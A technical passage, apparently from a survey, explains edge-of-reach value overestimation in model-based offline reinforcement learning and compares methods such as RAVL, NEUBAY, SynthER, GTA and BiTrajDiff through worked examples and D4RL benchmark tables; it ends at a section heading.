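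As an example, take a row of cells numbered from 0. The agent can stay where it is or move one cell left or right. Staying in cell 0 earns 1, everything else earns nothing, and γ = 0.9. The log covers cells 0 to 3, and rollouts last two steps and follow the true dynamics. A rollout from cell 3 can reach cell 4 at the first step, so training updates cell 4. It can reach cell 5 only at the second step, so cell 5 is edge-of-reach. Suppose the critic happens to start with a value of 20 there:

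| Cell | True value | Value after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 11.8 |
| 1 | 9 | 13.1 |
| 2 | 8.1 | 14.6 |
| 3 | 7.3 | 16.2 |
| 4 | 6.6 | 18 |
| 5 | 5.9 | 20 (never updated) |

The best policy stays in cell 0, but the learned policy walks right from every cell, towards a reward that does not exist. More rollouts don't help, because every rollout that reaches cell 5 ends there.

Sims and colleagues prove more generally that an error of ε at the last state of a k-step rollout can add as much as γ^(k−t)·ε to the error at step t. At γ = 0.99, an error of 100 at the end of a five-step rollout can add about 95 at the start.

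With a neural network, the error can also grow. Suppose the network's shared weights keep the value of cell 5 at 1.2 times the value of cell 4. Each backup then multiplies the value of cell 4 by 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08, so after 100 backups that value is about 2,200 times as large.

### Replacing the model with the true dynamics

To separate this problem from model error, Sims and colleagues replaced the learned dynamics model with the simulator itself and kept the short rollouts. The penalties in MOPO, MOReL and MOBILE all measure the model's uncertainty. With the true dynamics they are zero, so the three methods become the same algorithm. RAVL, the remedy that Sims and colleagues propose, keeps its protection. The table gives average normalised scores over six seeds:

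| Dataset | MOBILE, learned model | MOBILE, true dynamics | RAVL, learned model | RAVL, true dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| halfcheetah medium | 74.6 | 72.2 | 78.7 | 76.4 |
| halfcheetah medium-replay | 71.7 | 72.2 | 74.9 | 77.3 |
| halfcheetah medium-expert | 108.2 | 84.9 | 102.1 | 109.3 |
| hopper medium | 106.6 | 17.2 | 90.6 | 101.6 |
| hopper medium-replay | 103.9 | 71.5 | 103.1 | 101.1 |
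| hopper medium-expert | 112.6 | 6.1 | 110.1 | 107.2 |
| walker2d medium | 87.7 | 7.2 | 86.3 | 101.2 |
| walker2d medium-replay | 89.9 | 7.9 | 83.0 | 86.4 |
| walker2d medium-expert | 115.2 | 7.7 | 115.5 | 103.5 |
| Average | 96.7 | 38.5 | 93.8 | 96.0 |

Replacing MOBILE's learned model with the true dynamics cuts its average score by more than half. Sims and colleagues describe the existing methods as failing completely, which is true of walker2d and two of the hopper datasets. On halfcheetah, the score drops substantially on only one dataset. The other two halfcheetah datasets have the same score and standard deviation as each other under the true dynamics, so one of the entries may be a copying mistake.

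Training with a learned model and no penalty further supports this explanation. On walker2d's medium-expert data, the Q-values passed 10 billion. At γ = 0.99, rewards would have to be around 100 million per step to justify such values. The rewards in the model's rollouts averaged 3.96, the same as under the true dynamics, so the policy was not finding states where the model wrongly predicted huge rewards.

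Sims and colleagues also tested the cause directly in a two-dimensional world where each action moves the agent. Rollouts started in a central square and lasted 10 steps, while full episodes lasted 30. The policy improved for about 25 epochs, then began to move toward poorly covered states. By about epoch 160 it was reaching edge-of-reach states, and its performance collapsed. Training succeeded when the researchers inserted the correct values at those states alone, which made up only 0.4% of the states that training used.

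### Pessimism about the last state: RAVL

Nobody has the correct values in a real task, so RAVL (reach-aware value learning) trains an ensemble of N critics and uses the lowest estimate in every target:

y = r + γ · minᵢ Qᵢ(s′, π(s′))

The critics start from different random weights. Training on the same data brings their estimates closer together at states they train on, but not at edge-of-reach states. Suppose ten critics have an average estimate of 40 at one state of each kind, with normally distributed errors. If the standard deviation is 0.5 at the state they train on and 5 at the edge-of-reach state, the lowest of the ten estimates averages about 39.2 at the first and 32.3 at the second. RAVL also adds a term to the loss that keeps the critics from becoming too similar. It used ten critics on nearly every dataset.

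This ensemble comes from EDAC, a model-free method, but works differently on generated data. On logged data, the EDAC critics' estimates differ wherever the new policy's actions depart from the recorded ones. In a rollout, the new policy chooses every action, so the estimates differ mainly at states where training never updates the critics. RAVL can therefore be less restrictive. It scored 74.9 on the halfcheetah medium-replay data, compared with 61.3 for EDAC.

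Sims and colleagues argue that uncertainty penalties work on D4RL mostly because they happen to lower values near the edge of reach. On three datasets, they found correlations of 0.27 to 0.49 between MOPO's penalty and the variance of RAVL's critics. These correlations are moderate, so the penalties only partly overlap with RAVL's correction. The failure under true dynamics is stronger evidence, because it occurred when the penalties were zero.

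Sims and colleagues note that dynamics models for the main D4RL tasks are very accurate. Model error can still matter on other tasks. On tasks with camera images, RAVL worked better when combined with an ordinary uncertainty penalty.

### Does COMBO's penalty reach the last states?

COMBO lowers values at generated states without using an uncertainty estimate, so its penalty would remain even if the model were perfect. In theory, the penalty covers every state that the policy visits in the model over an unlimited horizon. The problem with last states does not arise there because the trajectories never end.

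Yu and colleagues' algorithm, however, generates k-step rollouts and stores them as transitions. If the penalty is computed at the starting states of those transitions, as the Bellman error is, it can lower values at s₀ to s_{k−1} but not at s_k. Adding logged states to the penalty, as they did on most tasks, doesn't change this. By definition, an edge-of-reach state never starts a generated transition, so the penalty would miss the same states that receive no Bellman update.

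COMBO can still limit the damage by lowering the values one step earlier. In the row of cells, suppose that β = 1, f = 0.5, and moves inside the log are equally common in both sources. COMBO then subtracts 2 from the value of each move that appears only in rollouts, here the moves from cell 3 to cell 4 and from cell 4 to cell 5. Moving right is now worth 16 from cell 4, 12.4 from cell 3, 11.2 from cell 2, 10.04 from cell 1 and 9.04 from cell 0. The policy correctly stays in cell 0, but it still moves right from the other logged cells.

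A larger β would correct those cells too, but β is fixed during training, while the value at the edge can keep growing. A network may also generalise the lower values at s_{k−1} to s_k, but this is not guaranteed. An implementation could remove the gap by including the last states of rollouts in the penalty. Sims and colleagues did not run COMBO with the true dynamics, so it is unknown how much the gap matters in practice.

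### One step or several: TATU's horizon sweep

Zhang and colleagues varied the maximum rollout length in TATU, which also ends a rollout early if its total uncertainty gets too high. These are average scores on the hopper's medium-replay data over five seeds, with standard deviations:

| Maximum length | MOPO with TATU | TD3+BC with TATU |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.7 ± 4.4 | 57.9 ± 1.9 |
| 3 | 100.4 ± 1.3 | 70.0 ± 4.9 |
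| 5 | 104.4 ± 0.9 | 65.7 ± 3.9 |
| 7 | 102.0 ± 0.7 | 71.1 ± 12.4 |
| 10 | 103.7 ± 1.6 | 71.0 ± 16.8 |

Nearly all of MOPO's improvement from longer rollouts comes from going from one step to three. Zhang and colleagues suggest that one-step rollouts are not diverse enough. The edge-of-reach problem is another possible explanation, because with one-step rollouts the critic never trains at any newly generated state.

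RAVL's result on the same dataset favours the second explanation. RAVL scored 103.1 with one-step rollouts, so one step can provide enough data if the value targets are conservative at the state where the rollout ends. The comparison is imperfect because half of RAVL's training data was real, compared with 5% for MOPO.

TD3+BC was less sensitive to rollout length. It trained mostly on real data, and its rollout actions imitated the logged ones, so its rollouts were less likely to reach unfamiliar states. Its results still became much less consistent at 7 and 10 steps. On the halfcheetah expert data, it did best with one-step rollouts. Zhang and colleagues explain that expert data covers a narrow region, which a rollout soon leaves.

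### Rolling out for hundreds of steps: NEUBAY

A different response is to keep the last state so far away that its value hardly matters. MOReL already used rollouts of up to 500 steps, but with its HALT penalty for uncertain regions. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, presented at ICML 2026, removes such penalties altogether. Its method, NEUBAY (for "neutral Bayesian"), treats an ensemble of dynamics models as a set of hypotheses about the environment and looks for the policy with the best average return across them:

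max over π of the average of J(π, m) over the models m

where J(π, m) is the return of policy π in model m. RAMBO, by contrast, maximises the return in the worst plausible model.

The policy depends on the whole history of states, actions and rewards in the current episode, which a recurrent network summarises. It can therefore use the results of its earlier actions to identify which of the models best fits its environment, without changing its weights.

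### The two-armed bandit

A bandit problem illustrates the benefit. Arm 0 gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.5. The log contains 1,000 pulls of arm 0 and none of arm 1. Reward models trained on this log make similar predictions for arm 0 but different ones for arm 1, where their estimated uncertainty is about ten times as large.

A conservative learner with a large enough uncertainty penalty always chooses arm 0. The Bayesian learner trained on models in which arm 1 is sometimes better and sometimes worse, so it tries arm 1 briefly and then commits to whichever arm seems better. In tests of 100 pulls, it did slightly worse than the conservative learner when arm 1 was worse and much better when arm 1 was better.

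The learner can gain far more by trying arm 1 than it can lose. Suppose it needs ten pulls to judge the arm. If arm 1 gives a reward with probability 0.01, the learner loses 4.9 on average over those pulls, out of the 50 that arm 0 would have earned. If the probability is 0.99, the learner gains 49.

The example relies on two favourable conditions. First, a bad pull does little harm, whereas a bad treatment or a fall may end the episode. The paper suggests restoring penalties where safety is critical. Second, the models' range of predictions for arm 1 has to include the true value. The log contains no data on that arm, so the range comes from the networks' design and random starting weights.

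### The H-step target

In a larger problem, the critic has to estimate values far beyond the log, and without a penalty it tends to overestimate them. NEUBAY relies on long rollouts to prevent this. Applying one-step backups along a rollout of H steps gives the first state-action pair the target

r̂₁ + γr̂₂ + … + γ^(H−1)·r̂_H + γ^H·Q(h_H, a_H)

where r̂₁ to r̂_H are predicted rewards and h_H is the history at the end. If the final value has an error of ε and the backup j steps from the start has a fitting error of δ_j, the total error at the start is at most

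δ₀ + γδ₁ + … + γ^(H−1)·δ_{H−1} + γ^H·ε

At γ = 0.99, an error of 100 in the final value contributes 53 after 64 steps and 0.6 after 512.

In the row of cells, 20-step rollouts would move the edge from cell 5 to cell 23. A false value of 20 there would be discounted to only 1.8 at cell 0 and 2.4 at cell 3, so the policy would correctly move left from every logged cell, but it would still move right from cell 9 onwards. Long rollouts thus reduce the effect of the false value more near the logged data than near the edge.

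The bound limits the distance from the policy's value in the model, which may be far from its value in the real environment. NEUBAY therefore needs a model that remains usable for hundreds of steps.

### Keeping long rollouts usable

Most changes to the standard recipe concern the dynamics models:

- **Truncation by uncertainty.** NEUBAY measures the disagreement among the models' mean predictions. A rollout ends when a single step's disagreement exceeds a chosen quantile ζ of the disagreement on the log, or when it reaches the task's time limit. The default, ζ = 1, uses the largest value in the log.
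- **Layer normalisation.** Each network rescales its hidden features to a fixed overall size before predicting the change in state. This limits the change in one step, so a predicted state can move away from its starting point only in proportion to the number of steps. On the halfcheetah's medium-expert data, predictions without this rescaling diverged after about ten steps.
- **More models.** NEUBAY uses 100 networks where MBPO uses a handful. Reducing the ensemble to five lowered the average on D4RL's walking robots from 80.1 to 65.9.
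- **One model per rollout.** NEUBAY uses the same network for a whole rollout instead of picking one at random for each step, so that each rollout shows the policy a single consistent environment.

The quantile ζ has a large effect on rollout length. Suppose disagreement in a rollout has the same distribution as in the log and is independent from step to step. With ζ = 0.9, each step has a 10% chance of ending the rollout, so it lasts about 10 steps on average and the final value keeps about 90% of its weight. With ζ = 0.99 it lasts about 100 steps, and with ζ = 0.999 about 1,000. With ζ = 1, no disagreement within the log's range would end it. TATU's rule is much stricter because it limits the running total of disagreement.

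When a rollout is truncated, the training target still bootstraps from the critic's value estimate for the last state. The future value is set to zero only when the episode truly ends, such as after a fall.

NEUBAY depends on disagreement rising when predictions go wrong. On the halfcheetah medium-expert dataset, the rank correlation between disagreement and accumulated error was 0.80. The image-based studies in the previous section found a much weaker relationship for unfamiliar actions, so the same rule may not work as well there.

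### Results on 33 datasets

With ζ = 1, the longest quarter of rollouts lasted at least 64 to 512 steps, depending on the dataset, in 21 of the 23 tasks with a 1,000-step limit. The table compares NEUBAY's average scores with those of the best conservative model-based method on each benchmark. NeoRL uses the same three robots as D4RL, but its data comes from less varied behaviour.

| Benchmark | Datasets | NEUBAY | Best conservative method |
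|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL walking robots | 12 | 80.1 | 83.6 (VIPO) |
| NeoRL walking robots | 9 | 64.7 | 73.3 (VIPO) |
| D4RL robotic hand | 6 | 21.1 | 28.1 (MoMo) |
| D4RL antmaze | 6 | 28.8 | 64.9 (LEQ) |

NEUBAY trails on all four averages, and by a wide margin in the mazes. It has the highest mean score on seven datasets, and three of those leads are statistically significant. On walker2d's medium data, it scored 106.4, compared with 95.5 for the previous best. On hopper's medium data, it scored 54.2, while MoMo reached 110.8.

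Coverage explains much of the pattern. The NEUBAY paper divides the datasets into three groups and counts how often the method is among the best:

- **Low-quality data:** 5 of 11 datasets.
- **Medium-quality data with moderate coverage:** 5 of 7.
- **Medium-quality data with narrow coverage:** 3 of 15.

The low-quality group resembles the bandit example, where the log contains no good behaviour to imitate. When the log is decent but narrow, staying close to it is safer, and the models have little basis for predicting the results of other behaviour. In the mazes, contact with the walls is also hard to model, and rewards are sparse.

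For each dataset, the researchers chose the share of real data and a learning rate based on how well the final policy performed in the true environment, as is common in the field.

### What accounts for NEUBAY's performance

Shortening the rollouts did the most damage. These are average scores for different truncation thresholds, leaving out the hand and maze tasks on which NEUBAY scored zero:

| ζ | D4RL walking robots | NeoRL | Robotic hand | Antmaze |
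|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.1 | 64.7 | 42.2 | 43.2 |
| 0.999 | 69.6 | 58.8 | 17.8 | 35.8 |
| 0.99 | 45.1 | 36.3 | 16.0 | 38.4 |
| 0.9 | 22.5 | 16.7 | 1.9 | 32.7 |

With ζ = 0.9, scores fell to 5 or less on 16 datasets, and the critic's values were far higher than the policies' actual performance. This is the failure Sims and colleagues describe. The comparison somewhat favours ζ = 1, because the other settings were tuned with that value.

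Memory mattered less on the walking robots than in the mazes. On the robots, a version whose policy saw only the current state scored 75.8 on D4RL and 66.8 on NeoRL, beating the full method on NeoRL. In the mazes, it averaged 1.3, compared with 43.2 for the full method. The gains on the walking robots therefore seem to come mainly from long rollouts and better models, with little from adapting during the episode.

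NEUBAY also keeps a little conservatism in its critics. It trains ten critics and, for each target, uses the lower estimate from two chosen at random. The paper describes this as ordinary protection against overestimation and reports that it plays a secondary role.

Restoring a small uncertainty penalty left the D4RL walking-robot average almost unchanged, at 79.8 to 80.4, while the largest penalty lowered it to 57.4. Some datasets benefited greatly, including hopper medium, where the score rose from 54.2 to 105.8. This suggests that the lack of conservatism had caused its low score. In the mazes, every penalty lowered performance.

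Long rollouts can therefore make up for missing pessimism, and so can short rollouts with cautious critics. On the 12 D4RL walking-robot datasets, NEUBAY averages 80.1, RAVL averages 77.3 with rollouts of one or five steps, and MOBILE averages 80.0 with short rollouts and a penalty.

Long rollouts can also work with a penalty. ADM-v2, another 2026 method discussed in the NEUBAY paper, runs its model for the full 1,000 steps of an episode and penalises uncertainty. It benefited most from long rollouts when the penalty was strong. When the penalty was weak, very long rollouts could lower performance because the penalty did less to protect the policy from the model's accumulated errors.

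## Trajectories generated by diffusion models

Diffusion models avoid the compounding errors of step-by-step rollouts by generating a whole transition, or a segment of many steps, at once. Offline RL algorithms usually train on these samples as if they were recorded data, without the penalties that MOPO or COMBO apply to rollouts.

### From noise to a transition

A diffusion model handles a transition as one list of numbers containing the state, action, reward and next state. Training adds random noise to recorded lists and fits a network D, the denoiser, to recover the originals. It minimises the average of ‖D(x + noise; σ) − x‖², where x is the recorded list and σ is the size of the noise. Generation then works backwards from noise:

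1. Draw a list of pure noise, with σ far larger than the spread of the data.
2. Use the denoiser to estimate the clean transition, D(x; σ).
3. Choose a smaller noise level σ′ and replace x with D(x; σ) + (σ′/σ) · (x − D(x; σ)).
4. Repeat from step 2 until the noise level reaches zero.

If σ′ is half of σ, step 3 moves x halfway to the estimate. The first estimates are close to the average of the dataset, and later ones converge to one plausible transition. The methods below use 20 to 256 steps, and several add a little fresh noise during sampling.

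Unlike a dynamics model, a diffusion model can generate the action and the next state together. It is trained to imitate transitions that obey the environment's dynamics, but nothing else makes its output obey them.

### Resampling the log: SynthER

*Synthetic Experience Replay* (Lu, Ball and colleagues, 2023) applied this recipe to single transitions, without guidance. Its method, SynthER, generated five million transitions from each D4RL dataset, and the learners trained on those alone (f = 0). On 12 locomotion datasets, TD3+BC averaged 60.0 with generated data and 59.0 with real data, while IQL averaged 63.7 and 62.1. With equal parts real and generated data, TD3+BC scored 59.2 and IQL 62.7. These differences are well within the noise, so the samples were about as good as the data they came from.

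The gains were larger when real data was scarce. Starting from 3% of walker2d's medium-expert data, SynthER brought the learners close to their scores on the full dataset. Its samples were further from the logged data than copies with added noise were, but they matched the true dynamics better. Generated data also made larger networks worthwhile. With about six times as many parameters, TD3+BC averaged 59.5 on real data and 65.9 on generated data.

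SynthER therefore seems to help mainly by reducing overfitting to a limited sample. It adds little state shift because its samples follow the log's distribution, and its next states resemble the starting states of other transitions, so the critic trains on them too. For the same reason, it does little about action shift, since actions the behaviour policy never took remain rare or absent. It also adds some error to the labels, especially for rare events. Lu and colleagues note that only about 0.0001% of transitions in walker2d's expert data end an episode. If the generator misses those, the critic has no examples of a fall.

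### Steering towards higher returns: GTA

*GTA* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2024) modifies recorded segments, usually 32 or 128 steps long, to improve them. It applies only a fraction μ of the full noise schedule, so that each segment keeps its overall shape. It then removes the noise while steering towards α times the segment's original return, with α typically between 1.1 and 1.5.

The steering method is called classifier-free guidance. During training, the network sometimes receives the return as an extra input and sometimes doesn't. During generation, GTA combines its two predictions of the noise:

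(1 + w) · (prediction with the return) − w · (prediction without it)

With w = 2 and predictions of 0.5 and 0.4, the result is 0.7. Guidance thus exaggerates whatever difference the return makes.

Lee and colleagues checked the generated data in the simulator. On halfcheetah's medium data, they compared three choices of target return:

| Target return | Error in next state (× 10⁻²) | True reward per step |
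|---|---|---|
| None | 0.91 | 4.84 |
| Original return × α | 0.85 | 6.08 |
| The same high return for every segment | 4.88 | 4.89 |

The logged data averages 4.77. A moderate target produced much better behaviour without reducing accuracy. A fixed high target conflicted with what remained of the original segment, producing transitions that broke the dynamics without earning much more reward. The multiplier α can also be too large. When μ was 0.5 or more, raising α from 1.4 to 2 lowered TD3+BC's score from about 58 to 54.

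GTA reduces action shift by adding examples of better actions, which an improving policy is likely to choose. But it adds state shift, and it also adds label errors if the guidance is too strong. Generating segments limits those errors, since a version that generated single transitions had at least five times the dynamics error.

These are average scores on nine walking-robot datasets over eight seeds. MCQ (mildly conservative Q-learning) is a less pessimistic relative of CQL.

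| Learner | Real data | SynthER | GTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD3+BC | 76.9 | 78.6 | 84.6 |
| CQL | 78.6 | 81.2 | 85.3 |
| IQL | 78.5 | 82.0 | 86.1 |
| MCQ | 84.5 | 82.8 | 85.9 |

Much of the gain comes from tuning. When Lee and colleagues chose μ, α and the segment length separately for different datasets, TD3+BC averaged 7.7 points more than with real data alone. With one cautious setting throughout (μ = 0.25, α = 1.1), it averaged 79.9, a gain of 3 points.

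GTA is also slow to train. Its diffusion model took 53 hours on one graphics card, compared with 1.7 hours for COMBO's dynamics models, though COMBO's slower policy training offset most of that difference.

### Steering towards the current policy

A high return is only a rough guide to what the current policy would do. Jackson, Matthews and colleagues (2024), in *Policy-Guided Diffusion*, use the policy itself. At each denoising step, they shift the actions in the direction that makes them more likely under the policy, and the denoiser adjusts the rest of the segment to fit. The samples approximately follow

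p(τ) ∝ p_log(τ) · ∏ π(a_t | s_t)^λ

where τ is a segment, p_log is its probability under the diffusion model fitted to the log, and λ is the strength of the guidance. Matching the new policy exactly would require dividing by the behaviour policy's probabilities, which are unknown. Jackson and colleagues leave that division out and argue that this usefully keeps samples near the data.

The state with three actions from the BCQ section shows the effect. The log has 60% A, 38% B and 2% C, and the new policy takes them 4%, 16% and 80% of the time. Applied to this single choice, the formula gives:

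| Source | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log (λ = 0) | 60% | 38% | 2% |
| Guided, λ = 1 | 23.8% | 60.3% | 15.9% |
| Guided, λ = 2 | 4.1% | 41.4% | 54.5% |
| Ordinary rollout | 4% | 16% | 80% |

At λ = 1, most samples contain B, which both policies take fairly often. Guidance therefore only partly reduces action shift, but it also relies less on what the model has learned about C. A larger λ increases that reliance.

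On the halfcheetah medium dataset, 16-step segments from a guided diffusion model had lower dynamics error than rollouts from a MOPO-style ensemble, with a similar average likelihood under the policy. The ensemble's error rose sharply for policies unlike the one that collected the data, while the diffusion model's error stayed about the same.

Jackson and colleagues trained only on generated data, which they regenerated with the latest policy every 250,000 updates. TD3+BC's average score over nine walking-robot datasets and four seeds was 44.5 with real data, 41.1 with unguided samples and 49.5 with guided ones. Three-quarters of the gain over real data came from the hopper's medium-replay dataset, where the score rose from 58.6 to 91.9. IQL gained one point, from 46.9 to 47.9, presumably because its targets never use the policy's own actions, which left less action shift to correct.

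### Joining segments: DiffStitch and BiTrajDiff

An offline learner can combine two recorded trajectories only if they meet. DiffStitch, a method from 2024, uses a diffusion model to generate segments that connect them. Qing, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *BiTrajDiff*, instead grow new trajectories in both directions from a recorded state, the anchor:

1. A forward model generates the states that could follow the anchor, and a backward model generates those that could precede it. Both steer towards a chosen return.
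2. The two halves meet at the anchor, giving nine states in all.
3. An inverse dynamics model, which takes two successive states and predicts the action between them, fills in the actions. A reward model fills in the rewards.
4. From each batch of 512 trajectories, a filter keeps the 256 whose states look most familiar, and a second filter keeps the 64 of those with the highest predicted reward.

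The learner trains on the logged data plus an extra 30% of generated data. Joining two trajectory halves adds no error of its own, because in a Markov decision process the joined trajectory is valid if both halves are.

Qing and colleagues illustrate the purpose of BiTrajDiff with two rooms connected by a doorway. The log has trajectories in each room but none that cross between them. Generators that worked in one direction rarely produced crossings, while BiTrajDiff produced them and improved the learner's success at crossing.

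BiTrajDiff thus reduces state shift where the log has a gap between familiar regions. Like ROMI's backward rollouts, it risks creating a false shortcut through a wall. The first filter would miss such a shortcut because it scores each state separately, and the states on both sides of the wall are familiar. The second filter favours high predicted rewards, including those that are high by mistake.

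The comparison below, presented at ICML 2026, is the most recent one covering all three learners. It gives average scores over five seeds for nine walking-robot datasets and six mazes:

| Tasks | Learner | Real data | SynthER | DiffStitch | BiTrajDiff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking robots | TD3+BC | 75.1 | 78.6 | 78.2 | 83.5 |
| Walking robots | CQL | 80.4 | 82.3 | 81.3 | 83.9 |
| Walking robots | IQL | 79.1 | 82.2 | 79.9 | 85.5 |
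| Mazes | TD3+BC | 34.5 | 37.9 | 38.8 | 45.6 |
| Mazes | CQL | 36.7 | 42.7 | 41.0 | 50.1 |
| Mazes | IQL | 51.2 | 64.0 | 50.0 | 69.7 |

CQL gained the least on the walking robots, but it gained 13 points in the mazes, where stitching matters more. On three tasks from OGBench, a newer benchmark, BiTrajDiff raised IQL's average score from 45.8 to 63.0, while DiffStitch raised it to 47.4.

The maze results depend heavily on the baseline. With IQL, 45 points of BiTrajDiff's 111-point total improvement came from one dataset, the large antmaze with "diverse" data. IQL trained on real data scored 18.0 there in the BiTrajDiff paper but 45.8 in the GTA paper. The two papers also report conflicting results for SynthER. On the nine mazes that Lee and colleagues used in the GTA paper, SynthER lowered IQL's average from 52.0 to 37.0. GTA raised the average to 59.2 based on the individual scores, although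 the paper reports 62.8. Lee and colleagues trained on SynthER's samples alone, so the learner may have lost the few transitions that reach the goal.

Qing and colleagues also tested forward and backward generation separately on the walking robots. TD3+BC averaged 78.3 with forward segments, 82.7 with backward segments and 83.5 with both. IQL averaged 80.0, 82.1 and 85.5, and CQL averaged 80.9, 81.9 and 83.9. Backward generation alone gave much of the benefit, as with ROMI in the mazes. Learners that train on individual transitions already use bootstrapping to connect segments that share a state, so joining the forward and backward segments should matter mainly for the filters.

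### When labels and states disagree

SynthER, GTA and policy-guided diffusion generate actions and rewards together with the states. BiTrajDiff adds the actions and rewards after generating the states, so it assigns an action to every pair of states, even if no action could lead from one to the other.

Suppose an agent moves along a line, and an action between −1 and 1 moves it by that distance. The diffusion model generates position 3 followed by position 5. No action moves the agent that far, but the inverse dynamics model still has to output one, probably close to 1. The stored transition then has action 1 leading from 3 to 5, when it really leads to 4. If the value rises by 10 per unit of distance, the target is 9.9 too high at γ = 0.99. CQL's penalty offers little protection here, because the error is in the next state and action 1 may be common at position 3.

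Such errors add up when a target spans several generated steps. Qing and colleagues trained TD3+BC with n-step targets on the hopper's medium-replay data. As n rose from 2 to 15, the score with DiffStitch's data fell from 71.5 to 39.6, while the score on real data stayed near 65. They attribute such declines partly to accumulated errors from the inverse dynamics model. The score with BiTrajDiff's data fell less, from 85.0 to 71.3.

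Generated rewards can also conflict with the generated states. Lee and colleagues tried fixing each reward at 1.3 times its recorded value during denoising, so that the model had to generate states and actions to match. The dynamics error rose from 0.92 × 10⁻² to 8.51 × 10⁻², and the true reward was lower than with ordinary GTA. On the hopper's medium data, the learner's score fell from 60.3 to 50.7. Relabelling GTA's finished segments with a separate reward model made almost no difference on halfcheetah's medium data (58.0 against 57.7), so the rewards that GTA generates there seem to be about as good as predicted ones.

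### The conservative term on diffusion data

Generated samples weaken CQL's penalty even if α stays the same. In the tabular formula, an action's value falls by α(μ/π_β − 1), where π_β is its share of the data. With α = 1 and μ = 0.5, the value of action C falls by 24 when it makes up 2% of the data, but by only 2.15 when guided samples raise its share to 15.9%. COMBO would lower the value of such generated actions, but here CQL and TD3+BC's cloning term both treat them as recorded behaviour. The weaker penalty helps when the samples are good and accurate, but otherwise it removes protection.

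None of these papers retuned the conservative term for generated data. Jackson and colleagues kept the settings tuned on real data, Qing and colleagues used those from the original papers, and Lee and colleagues used those from standard code libraries but increased the batch size for every method. The gains therefore come from generated data and conservatism together, so they don't show how much conservatism the learner still needs. Jackson and colleagues leave training without conservatism to future work.

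On halfcheetah's medium-expert data, replacing real data with SynthER's samples lowered MCQ's score from 80.5 to 45.6, but CQL's only from 95.9 to 95.3. This is weak evidence that the strength of the penalty still matters, because MCQ and CQL also differ in other ways.

*Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning with Classifier-Free Diffusion Generation* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) does switch off the conservative penalty for some generated data. It generates some samples that resemble the original log and others that resemble newly collected online data. Methods that penalize only offline data then apply the penalty to the first kind and not the second. The paper reports an average improvement of 15% across three learners, but those learners keep collecting real transitions, which can correct overestimates.

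## The share of real data and the stability of training

The share of real data, f, differs widely between methods. MOPO-style learners often train on batches with 5% real transitions, COMBO uses at least 50%, and SynthER works with none. On one hopper dataset, increasing f from 0.05 to 0.9 raised one learner's score from 9 to 69 and lowered another's from 104 to 85.

### Opposite trends on the same data

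Zhang and colleagues ran that comparison with TATU's truncated rollouts on the hopper's medium-replay data. These are average scores and standard deviations over five seeds:

| Real share f | MOPO with TATU | TD3+BC with TATU |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 104.4 ± 0.9 | 9.1 ± 4.4 |
| 0.25 | 101.5 ± 3.8 | 39.7 ± 15.6 |
| 0.5 | 101.1 ± 2.7 | 65.4 ± 1.2 |
| 0.7 | 92.9 ± 2.9 | 65.7 ± 3.9 |
| 0.9 | 85.1 ± 12.4 | 68.8 ± 17.9 |

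Plain TD3+BC (f = 1) scored 60.9. Adding generated data seriously reduced the score at f = 0.05 and f = 0.25 and raised it a little from f = 0.5 upwards, though the gain at f = 0.9 is only about one standard error.

TD3+BC's imitation term explains part of the contrast. It pulls the policy towards generated actions as strongly as towards real ones, whereas MOPO's penalty lowers the reward for uncertain transitions. In the earlier example with a real action of 0.2 and a generated one of 0.8, the action that minimises the imitation penalty is 0.26 for f = 0.9 and 0.77 for f = 0.05, if both sources visit the state equally often.

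Imitation can't be the whole explanation. TATU's autoencoder should keep many actions in the TD3+BC rollouts close to recorded ones, and behavioural cloning scored 16.6 on this dataset, so even a policy that only copied the log should beat 9.1. The autoencoder also has to extrapolate at states missing from the log, and at f = 0.05 the critic gets 95% of its targets from the model. The sweep doesn't separate these causes.

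The two learners also use different rollout policies. MOPO's rollouts follow the current policy, so raising f leaves fewer predicted outcomes for the actions that the policy prefers. This brings back action shift, and SAC, MOPO's underlying algorithm, has no other protection against it. At f = 1, MOPO would reduce to SAC on a fixed log, which barely beat a random policy on the hopper's medium data, so MOPO's score would probably drop much further between f = 0.9 and f = 1.

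A low f makes the policy depend on the quality of the generated actions, but this does not always harm imitation. TD3+BC did about as well on SynthER's samples alone as on real data. The advertising system at ByteDance avoided the dependence by applying its imitation term only to real transitions.

Zhang and colleagues recommend a small f for poor datasets and a larger one for expert data when the learner is model-free. Their published sweep covers one dataset, so it doesn't test this advice.

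The effect of f also depends on the number of generated transitions. If a strict filter shrinks D_model from a million transitions to 50,000, each remaining transition is sampled 20 times as often, because f fixes the proportion of generated data in each batch. This may be why MOPO, trained at f = 0.05, did so badly with TATU's strictest threshold.

### Small and large additions of diffusion data

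Qing and colleagues varied the amount of BiTrajDiff data that they added to walker2d's medium-replay log. They report the ratio of generated to recorded data, so an addition of 100% doubles the dataset. The second column converts this to f, assuming that batches draw evenly from the combined data:

| Generated data added | Real share f | IQL | TD3+BC | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 73.3 ± 7.5 | 80.9 ± 6.0 | 82.1 ± 1.8 |
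| 10% | 0.91 | 78.7 ± 2.4 | 82.0 ± 5.5 | 84.0 ± 3.1 |
| 20% | 0.83 | 84.2 ± 1.3 | 87.5 ± 1.0 | 83.9 ± 2.0 |
| 30% | 0.77 | 87.6 ± 2.2 | 89.9 ± 1.4 | 84.8 ± 1.5 |
| 40% | 0.71 | 88.7 ± 4.5 | 86.7 ± 2.9 | 84.7 ± 2.1 |
| 50% | 0.67 | 81.6 ± 5.6 | 86.4 ± 2.7 | 86.3 ± 2.1 |
| 100% | 0.5 | 84.5 ± 10.2 | 86.7 ± 2.4 | 83.9 ± 3.3 |

Qing and colleagues conclude that a generated-data ratio of 30% to 50% works best and that 100% hinders learning by adding too much noise. Their scores support a weaker claim, because at 100% all three learners still average higher than without generated data, and IQL scores higher than at 50%. The clearest sign of a problem at 100% is that IQL's standard deviation rises to 10.2. CQL's scores barely change with the ratio.

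This range stops at f = 0.5, where TD3+BC's problems began in the TATU sweep. The two sets of results are therefore compatible, although the robots and generators differ. Neither supports one best value of f for all learners.

### MBPO on a second benchmark

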